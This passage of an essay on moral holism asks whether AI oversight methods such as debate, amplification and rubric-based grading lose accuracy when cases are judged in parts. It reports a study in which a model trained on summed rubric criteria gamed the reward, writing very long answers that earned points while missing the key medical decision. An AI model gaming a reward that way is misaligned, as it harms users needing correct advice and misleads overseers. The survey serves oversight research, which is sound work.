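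Another participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were similar in other ways. Keswani and colleagues count this as a weight that depends on context, but fixed weights could produce the same experience. A two-year difference in waiting time may be outweighed by a ten-year difference in expected life but may outweigh a one-year difference, even though each year of waiting counts the same in both cases.

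Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear formulas are hard to justify as a description of moral thinking. Such formulas could still predict well in the kidney studies, since a formula can predict choices without describing how people reach them. Prediction may be enough for a hospital that wants to know what a committee would decide. But H needs to know why a promise doesn't count in order to ask the right subquestion about the next promise.

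### Moral judgment as categorization

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, doubt that people have a fixed set of weights or principles. On their account, people judge an act by categorizing it as "morally right", "morally wrong" or "not morally relevant", using the same general skill they use to decide what to pack in a suitcase. Just as frequent travellers learn to pack quickly, people learn through practice to judge familiar acts automatically. But each judgment depends on the situation and on what the person judging is trying to do.

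An experiment about basketballs illustrates how context affects categories. Participants were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading about one being used when a boat sank than after reading about a well-worn one. McHugh and colleagues think that moral features become noticeable in a similar way. Someone who has often judged hitting and kicking to be wrong may come to think that causing harm is wrong, and this may look like a principle. McHugh and colleagues hold that such generalizations are "not true rules", because the person is still categorizing case by case.

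This is close to Dancy's account of how people learn about cruelty from experience. If McHugh and colleagues are right, H can't just look up how much a promise counts. When H judges a promise in isolation, the answer will depend on the kind of promise H imagines.

But the account is about how people judge, whereas holism is about what is actually a reason. The basketball floats in both sentences, and only the reader's attention to that fact changes. Dancy's holism requires a change in what a fact counts for as well. Some of the variation McHugh and colleagues describe is also not a sign of good judgment. People may react differently to "a massacre of innocent civilians" and to "collateral damage", even if both phrases describe the same deaths.

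In *moral dumbfounding*, people condemn a harmless taboo act but can't give any reason for condemning it. McHugh and colleagues explain this as a habit that people have never had to defend, because nobody discusses such acts. McDowell thinks a good judge may be unable to state a rule for a correct verdict. But someone with an unexamined habit can't state one either, so being unable to state a rule is no evidence of good judgment.

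People judge the same kind of act differently in different settings. For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues asked 101 people to judge 300 short scenarios about six kinds of act, such as stealing and killing to protect someone. When a farmer shot a stranger walking toward his barn late at night, 59 percent supported the farmer and 18 percent blamed him, while other killings drew much more blame. Ross could explain this by saying that killing always counts against an act but that protecting people sometimes outweighs it. To test holism against Ross's view, researchers would have to vary several features independently and see whether the effect of one depends on the others.

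### Dawes and the need for an outcome

People may combine considerations in complicated ways without doing it well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed research in which simple weighted sums predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' intuition did. Dawes argued that even "improper" models, whose weights nobody has optimized, can predict well.

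*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an example from Dawes's own university department. Professors read each graduate applicant's whole file and gave a single rating from 1 to 6. Dawes instead put each applicant's undergraduate grades, test scores and the rigor of their college on a common scale and added them up. The sum predicted first-year performance better than the professors' ratings did.

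Later research mostly supports this, although the advantage is modest. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of studies in psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that found an advantage of about an eighth of a standard deviation. It also reports a proposal to let people choose what to look at and have a formula combine the results. If amplification worked this way, H would still choose the subquestions, but a formula would combine the answers, which is the step particularists most want a person to take.

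Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. As *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* explains, a rule gives the same information the same weight each time, which people generally fail to do. But to find the best weights, or to show that a formula beats an expert, researchers need an outcome to check the judgments against. In Dawes's example, they could wait a year and see how the students did. Without those results, they would have known only that the professors and the sum disagreed about some applicants.

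Nobody can check later whether it was right to tell the patient's sister, but the clinic could find out whether she carried the gene, or whether relatives who receive such warnings usually get tested. A formula might well predict those facts better than a doctor, so Dawes's findings are a good reason to use formulas for some of H's factual subquestions. They don't show that a formula would weigh the sister's interests against the promise better than a person would.

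Researchers sometimes use another expert's opinion in place of an outcome. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* compares experts with linear models of their judgments. In one study it covers, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and the standard of correctness was a single physician's judgment. The linear models came closer to that standard than the physicians did. In another, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe antidepressants, and they agreed with an expert on the guidelines slightly more often than their models did. The clinic could use a panel of ethicists in the same way, but a formula would then score well by agreeing with the panel even where the panel was wrong.

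Consistency has some value even when there is no outcome. If someone gives the kidney to a different patient when the same question comes up again, at least one of the two choices was a mistake, unless the patients deserved it equally. A formula fitted to the person's choices would remove such contradictions. It would also remove an exception made once for a good reason, because one choice has little influence on weights fitted to 480 choices. The choices alone don't show which departures from the formula are mistakes and which were made for good reasons.

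### Cases that nobody asked about

The kidney studies show that an additive formula can fit a particular set of cases almost perfectly, but holism is a claim about possible cases, including those no study has tested. Suppose a study had asked people about a thousand of Ana's promises, none of which involved a threat. The correct formula was −2 + 3P − 3PT, where P stands for the promise and T for the threat. If T is always 0, the last term disappears, and −2 + 3P fits every case exactly. The data would look additive, but −2 + 3P would fail for any promise that did involve a threat.

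Researchers tend to leave such complications out. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that the people who write moral test cases decide much of what matters morally beforehand. They remove irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake, and end with a forced choice. Readers can assume that everything mentioned matters. The kidney studies, for example, included no patient who had bribed a doctor to exaggerate their life expectancy, and participants had no way to take such a fact into account. Within such limits, a hospital could reasonably rank patients with an additive formula, as long as someone looked out for facts that were not on the form.

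A poor additive fit doesn't establish holism, because an atomist can include the qualifying condition in the reason itself and say that crossing illegally *while old enough to know better* always counts against a pedestrian. The atomist and holist descriptions predict the same choices, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

A poor fit also doesn't show that the people who made the choices were right. The Moral Machine formula needs extra terms both because people excuse children and because they readily blame men and large people. Someone has to make a moral judgment about these interactions to decide which of them are justified. Researchers could show people the pattern in their choices and ask whether they stand by it. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds just from explaining their reasons. Many people would probably stand by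 excusing children, but few would defend assuming that a pedestrian was at fault because he was large.

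## Whether judging in parts gives worse verdicts than judging the whole

In the Moral Machine and kidney studies, people judged whole cases, and researchers looked for the parts afterwards. To test debate or amplification, researchers have to ask people to judge parts of something they haven't seen whole. The research organisation Ought described an early attempt in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

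### Film reviews in pieces

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert chose quotes to undermine each step. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step did. Some judged whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim, and others judged whether the quotes established a subclaim.

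Participants guessed right on 20 of 51 claims when they had no evidence. Judging the arguments step by step gave the right answer for 34 of the 49 claims that Ought analysed, or 69 percent. Ten of the 11 claims that passed were true, but 14 true claims failed. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-off for passing a step after seeing the results. Accuracy was 59 and 55 percent with two other reasonable cut-offs, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time.

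Some of the mistakes are what a holist would expect. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", and anyone who saw only those words might well agree. But the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. Ought describes such quotes as making a claim seem more than 60 percent likely on their own, but less than 10 percent likely to someone who has read the review. The second expert could reply only with quotes of up to 200 characters, while the facts that cancelled the evidence might be spread over 5,000 characters. In a debate, Bob could simply say that the characters are adults, and Ought suggested allowing such replies.

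True claims failed for a similar reason. One review has a paragraph about a woman's miserable day, in which a stranger gives away a plot twist in the book she is reading. The paragraph makes the film sound good, though no single sentence in it does.

Ought did not ask a comparable group to read each review and judge the same claims. The only people who had read the reviews were the experts, who had written the claims and set the correct answers. So the experiment shows that people can judge some arguments in pieces, but not how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

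### Checklists against overall scores

Most of the newer evidence comes from developers who use one AI model to grade another's answers. The grader often works from a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and a program adds up the weighted results. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees all the criteria at once and gives a single score. Explicit aggregation is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

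The grader reads the whole answer either way, so these studies can show whether adding is a bad way to combine judgments, or whether a checklist helps, but not what happens when someone judges one page of a file without knowing what is on the other pages.

Checklists often help. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), graders that split broad criteria into finer ones agreed with people's preferences between open-ended answers more often than graders without a checklist did. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained on checklists written by people did better than models trained on a grader's overall score. Checklists written by a model had a smaller and less consistent advantage. Similarly, H would gain much from asking subquestions only if they were good ones.

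Overall scores also vary when the same grader repeats a rating. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 AI graders rated the same answers ten times each, and even the most consistent gave their own most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time. Narrower questions don't necessarily solve this. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), different graders agreed about 90 percent of the time on single attributes of an answer, counting only attributes on which both had reached a clear view. When each grader read the answers just once, agreement was 76.5 percent on attributes and 76.7 percent on which answer was better overall.

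What the grader can see while judging a criterion may matter more than whether there are criteria. *CriterAlign* (2026) describes attempts to predict which of two pieces of code people would prefer. A grader that scored each piece separately on every criterion was right 47.5 percent of the time when all criteria had equal weight, and 49.6 percent when a model chose the weights. Replacing the sum with an overall comparison at the end raised this only to 50.3 percent. When the grader compared the two pieces side by side on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8 percent, 1.4 points better than a single overall judgment. Judging in parts was therefore much worse than judging the whole when each piece was scored alone, but slightly better when the grader had the other piece in view. The task was very different from ethical judgment, and the added context was another answer rather than the rest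 of a case, but this is one of the few comparisons that includes all three methods.

Evidence from essay marking is inconclusive. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) finds that AI graders agreed best with human markers on a collection where each essay had one overall mark, and only moderately on a collection where each had six separate marks. But the essays also differed between the collections, so the number of marks may not explain the difference in agreement.

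### When adding makes the answers worse

Adding up criteria can do more harm in training than in grading, because training pushes a model toward the easiest way to earn points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to give medical advice and rewarded it with a weighted sum of criteria. Its score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which tested whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user said only that their baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

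The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined the results. In one version, they put the criteria into groups, and a group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about 9 of the 28 lost points. In another, the grader read the entire list and gave one score, which recovered about 11.

Grouping works because it makes the value of one criterion depend on the others. Suppose a group contains three criteria, each with a weight of 1. Under a sum, meeting the third always earns 1 point. In a group, the expected gain from meeting it is

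3 × (chance of meeting the first) × (chance of meeting the second)

which is 3 points if the answer is certain to meet the other two, 0.75 if it has an even chance of meeting each, and nothing if it is certain to miss one. Advice to drink plenty of water is then worthless in an answer that fails to send a dying patient to hospital, so sending the patient to hospital is an enabler in the particularists' sense.

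Before any training, the researchers also edited 300 of the model's answers to see what each scoring method would reward. The last column shows their own method, which rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed every score by about 1 point, so smaller differences mean little.

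| Change to the answer | Criteria added up | Criteria in groups | Groups with a voiding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommends a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Leaves out the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Leaving out the most important advice barely lowered the score when the parts were added up, and grouping alone did not fix that. A model trained with the full method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well above 26.0 but below the untrained model's 54.1.

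An AI grader applied the physicians' criteria, which are themselves a checklist. But two graders that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in about 66 and 94 percent of comparisons. In dialogue and writing, the same two graders preferred the model trained on sums. So adding does not always make the result worse, and medicine may be unusual in how much depends on a single decision. Much also depends on a single decision in many ethical cases.

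Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, study criteria that should count only under a condition. A penalty for leaving out a warning about medical uncertainty, for example, should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Before training, they record which criteria depend on which. The grader then estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion, and a formula reduces that estimate if the criterion it depends on is in doubt:

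adjusted estimate = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the grader's estimate for the criterion, q is its estimate for the condition that the criterion depends on, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the condition fails. Suppose the grader is 90 percent sure that an answer uses evidence well but only 50 percent sure that its facts are right. With λ = 0.2, the credit for using evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54. If λ is 0, a condition that certainly fails removes all the credit, as a disabler would.

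Lv and colleagues trained two models on health, writing and legal tasks. Average scores were 66.4 and 66.6 with plain addition, and 72.6 and 73.9 with the adjustment. A third method, which made an all-or-nothing decision about each condition, did worse than plain addition, at 64.0 and 64.1. If a grader using that method wrongly decides that a condition fails, it throws away everything that depends on it. H′ could make the same mistake about the clinic's promise by treating a rude remark to the nurse as a threat. The adjustment keeps some credit while the grader is unsure, but it still relies on someone having listed the dependency in advance.

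*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found less benefit from changing the combination rule. When the criteria and the grader's judgment of each one stayed the same, neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the results, and one change in weighting helped by only 0.27 percentage points. The choice of criteria mattered more. New weights would not have helped with Ana's promise either, because no fixed weights can make a threat cancel a promise.

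### Scoring moral reasoning by items

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, apply itemised scoring to ethics. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and asked 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about them, at least 20 per dilemma and 23,018 in all. Each criterion has to test a single aspect of the reasoning, and criteria may not overlap. Their weights run from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful, with no zero. An AI grader marks each criterion, and the score is

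score = Σ rⱼ|pⱼ| / Σ|pⱼ|

where pⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and rⱼ is 1 if the response does what it should and −1 if it doesn't. For a criterion with a negative weight, doing what it should means avoiding the fault.

This rule is additive, so no criterion can change how much another counts, and interactions between considerations can appear only within a single criterion. About a quarter of the criteria are in a category called "Logical Process", which covers whether the response explains how considerations bear on one another. The 2025 models that Chiu and colleagues tested did worst in this category, satisfying on average 47.9 percent of its criteria (the text of the paper gives 41.5), compared with 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice.

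A made-up rubric for the clinic shows what the rule can miss. Suppose a response earns 2 points for mentioning the promise of secrecy, 2 for mentioning that the patient threatened the nurse, 3 for mentioning the sister's plan to have children and 3 for explaining that the threats cancel the promise. One response mentions all the facts but treats the promise as binding and concludes that the clinic should say nothing. It scores (2 + 2 + 3 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Another explains that the threats cancel the promise but forgets the sister's plans, and also scores (2 + 2 + 3 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) complain more generally in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that this kind of scoring can reward a model for listing considerations without integrating them.

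MoReBench can't show whether judging in parts leads to wrong verdicts, because it is designed not to score verdicts. Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. Chiu and colleagues consider this a strength, since reasonable people may disagree about a dilemma.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reuse the MoReBench dilemmas to argue that models reason better than their scores suggest. They asked models to write the criteria instead of answering the dilemma. Lists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the points in the human criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9. This favors H, because a model that leaves a consideration out of its overall analysis may still produce it when asked for a list.

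Zhu and Lazar also had models rewrite the 44 percent of human criteria that they considered too specific, and average scores rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They see the original wording as a flaw. Some criteria, for example, required a response to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning, which a particularist would want to keep. If the rewriting separated considerations from their effect on the case, scores may have risen partly because the criteria no longer tested the step where a holist expects mistakes. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists can't yet test whether a recommendation fits the argument for it.

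AI graders may also be a poor substitute for people on such questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how closely AI graders agreed with people to how closely people agreed with each other. Agreement between graders and people was 88 percent of the human level on a criterion that was easy to verify, but only 58 and 66 percent on two subjective criteria.

### What the debate experiments tested

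In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers, each revealing short quotes from it. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from one person who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

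The remaining 16 percent is not a fair measure of what the judges lost by not reading the story. The questions came from a set that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so careful reading of the whole story was bound to score 100 percent. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story had got them wrong, so a hurried judgment of the whole case may be worse than a judgment from well-chosen parts. Almost half of the judges' mistakes happened because the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which more skilled debaters might have found.

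More recent debate experiments with AI judges use problems that a computer can check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with letting the first model defend its answer without a critic. For three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. In those pairs, it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked far fewer claims for itself once it could summarise what the critic said.

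This could be a serious problem at the clinic. A judge can check a criticism of a program by working through an example, but it is less clear how to check Alice's statement that a threat cancels a promise. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism helped as much as a longer exchange. Moral debates may need the longer exchange more, for instance if Bob replies that the threats were obviously a joke. Elasky and colleagues leave to future work whether their findings extend to subjects without an automatic check.

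Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where debate is most needed, but they trained their models only on mathematics. At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7 percent of new problems, compared with 72.6 percent for a model rewarded by a judge that saw no criticism. A model rewarded according to the correct answers solved 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues limited critics to 150 words, and acknowledge that this may keep a critic from making a subtle point clearly. Bob could report a threat in ten words, but he might need more than 150 to explain why a nurse's tears, a change of shift and a vague complaint suggest that there was one.

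People who judge debates also respond to things other than evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. A fair comparison of judging in parts and judging the whole therefore has to present the facts in the same style in both.

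None of these debate experiments used ethical questions, and none of the rubric studies had people judge the same ethical cases both whole and in parts.

### Finding the features that matter

Judging a case in parts requires first deciding what the parts are. Kierans and colleagues argue that there is no general method for working out which features of a situation are morally relevant. Researchers usually solve the problem separately for each task, for example by asking a model to pick out the important facts in many variations of one scenario. The results don't carry over to new situations. A test can therefore cover only the features its designers thought of.

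Most tests also give the model those features. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that almost all used cases already reduced to the facts that matter, which they call *moral packaging*. They counted only one paper in which models had to find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging.

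Packaging a case as a short summary makes the question look easier to split than it is. Almost anyone would ask about the threats if a two-paragraph summary of the clinic's problem mentioned them, but in the full file the only clue may be a line about tears. Packaging also helps people who judge the case whole, because they don't have to find that line among a hundred others. So we can't tell from results on packaged cases which method would do better with the full file.

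### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better test would use the same ethical cases with and without a planted disabler. Each case would be a realistic file of perhaps 20 pages, in which one consideration, such as a promise, decides the verdict. Each case needs four versions, as in the table for Ana's promise: one with the promise and the threats that disable it, one with only the promise, one with only the threats, and one with neither. In the versions without threats, an irrelevant incident of the same length replaces them.

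The main comparison is between the two versions that contain the promise. The other two test whether the threats are a disabler. If adding threats changes the correct verdict even when nobody promised anything, the threats are a separate reason, and an atomist could explain the result just as well.

Different people would judge each case in one of three ways:

- **Whole.** One person reads the entire file and gives a verdict.
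- **Isolated parts.** One person, in the role of H, knows the question but hasn't read the file. H writes subquestions, several people each answer one from a few pages, and H gives a verdict based on their answers.
- **Parts with context.** H and the others do the same, but each person also sees the earlier questions and answers and can reply that the answer depends on something else. H can then ask about it.

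Each method should get the same total working time, or judging in parts might do better only because more people worked on it. H must not know which version of the file the others have, because someone who knew about the threats would ask about them straight away. But someone who wrote the subquestions before the experimenters added the threats would have no chance of finding them.

The correct verdicts would come from a panel whose members read everything, discuss the case and take as long as they need. Michael and colleagues similarly got their answers from readers with unlimited time. This favours the whole-case method somewhat, because the panel also judges whole cases. To reduce that advantage, the panel could read the best argument from each method before settling on a verdict, without knowing which method produced it. The experimenters should report separately the cases on which the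 panel still disagrees.

Judging in parts might be less accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with holism, so the important figure is how much *more* it loses when there is a disabler. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Method | Correct verdicts without threats | Correct verdicts with threats |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 90% | 85% |
| Isolated parts | 86% | 58% |
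| Parts with context | 87% | 80% |

The extra loss from isolated parts would be (85 − 58) − (90 − 86) = 23 percentage points. With context it would be (85 − 80) − (90 − 87) = 2 points. These results would support both the argument from holism against isolated judgments and the defenders' reply that H can pass the context along. If the extra loss were 20 points even with context, that would count against the reply. If it were close to zero for both methods, disablers would be no special problem for judging in parts, at least in cases like these.

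If people are right about 80 percent of the time, the experiment would need roughly 500 verdicts for each of the six figures in the table, or 3,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra loss of 10 percentage points. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, so this is feasible, although each verdict from parts requires answers from several people. The experimenters would also need many different cases, because 500 verdicts on one promise would be weak evidence about other disablers.

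The experimenters could use the records to find where the mistakes came from. If no answer mentioned the threats, H needed better subquestions. If an answer did mention them and H still gave the promise its full weight, the mistake was in combining the answers. The experimenters could also ask everyone who judged a reason to rate its weight as a number, then add up the numbers and compare the totals with H's verdicts. In some files, they could replace the disabler with an ordinary opposing reason. If judging in isolated parts went equally badly with those files, the problem would be that people overlook facts of every kind.

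Finally, the experimenters should vary the length of the file and whether one page records the threats or three separate notes only hint at them. Someone reading a whole 20-page file has a good chance of connecting the notes. If the file has 2,000 pages, that person may never reach the second note, and H's helpers might do better even if each sees only a fragment.
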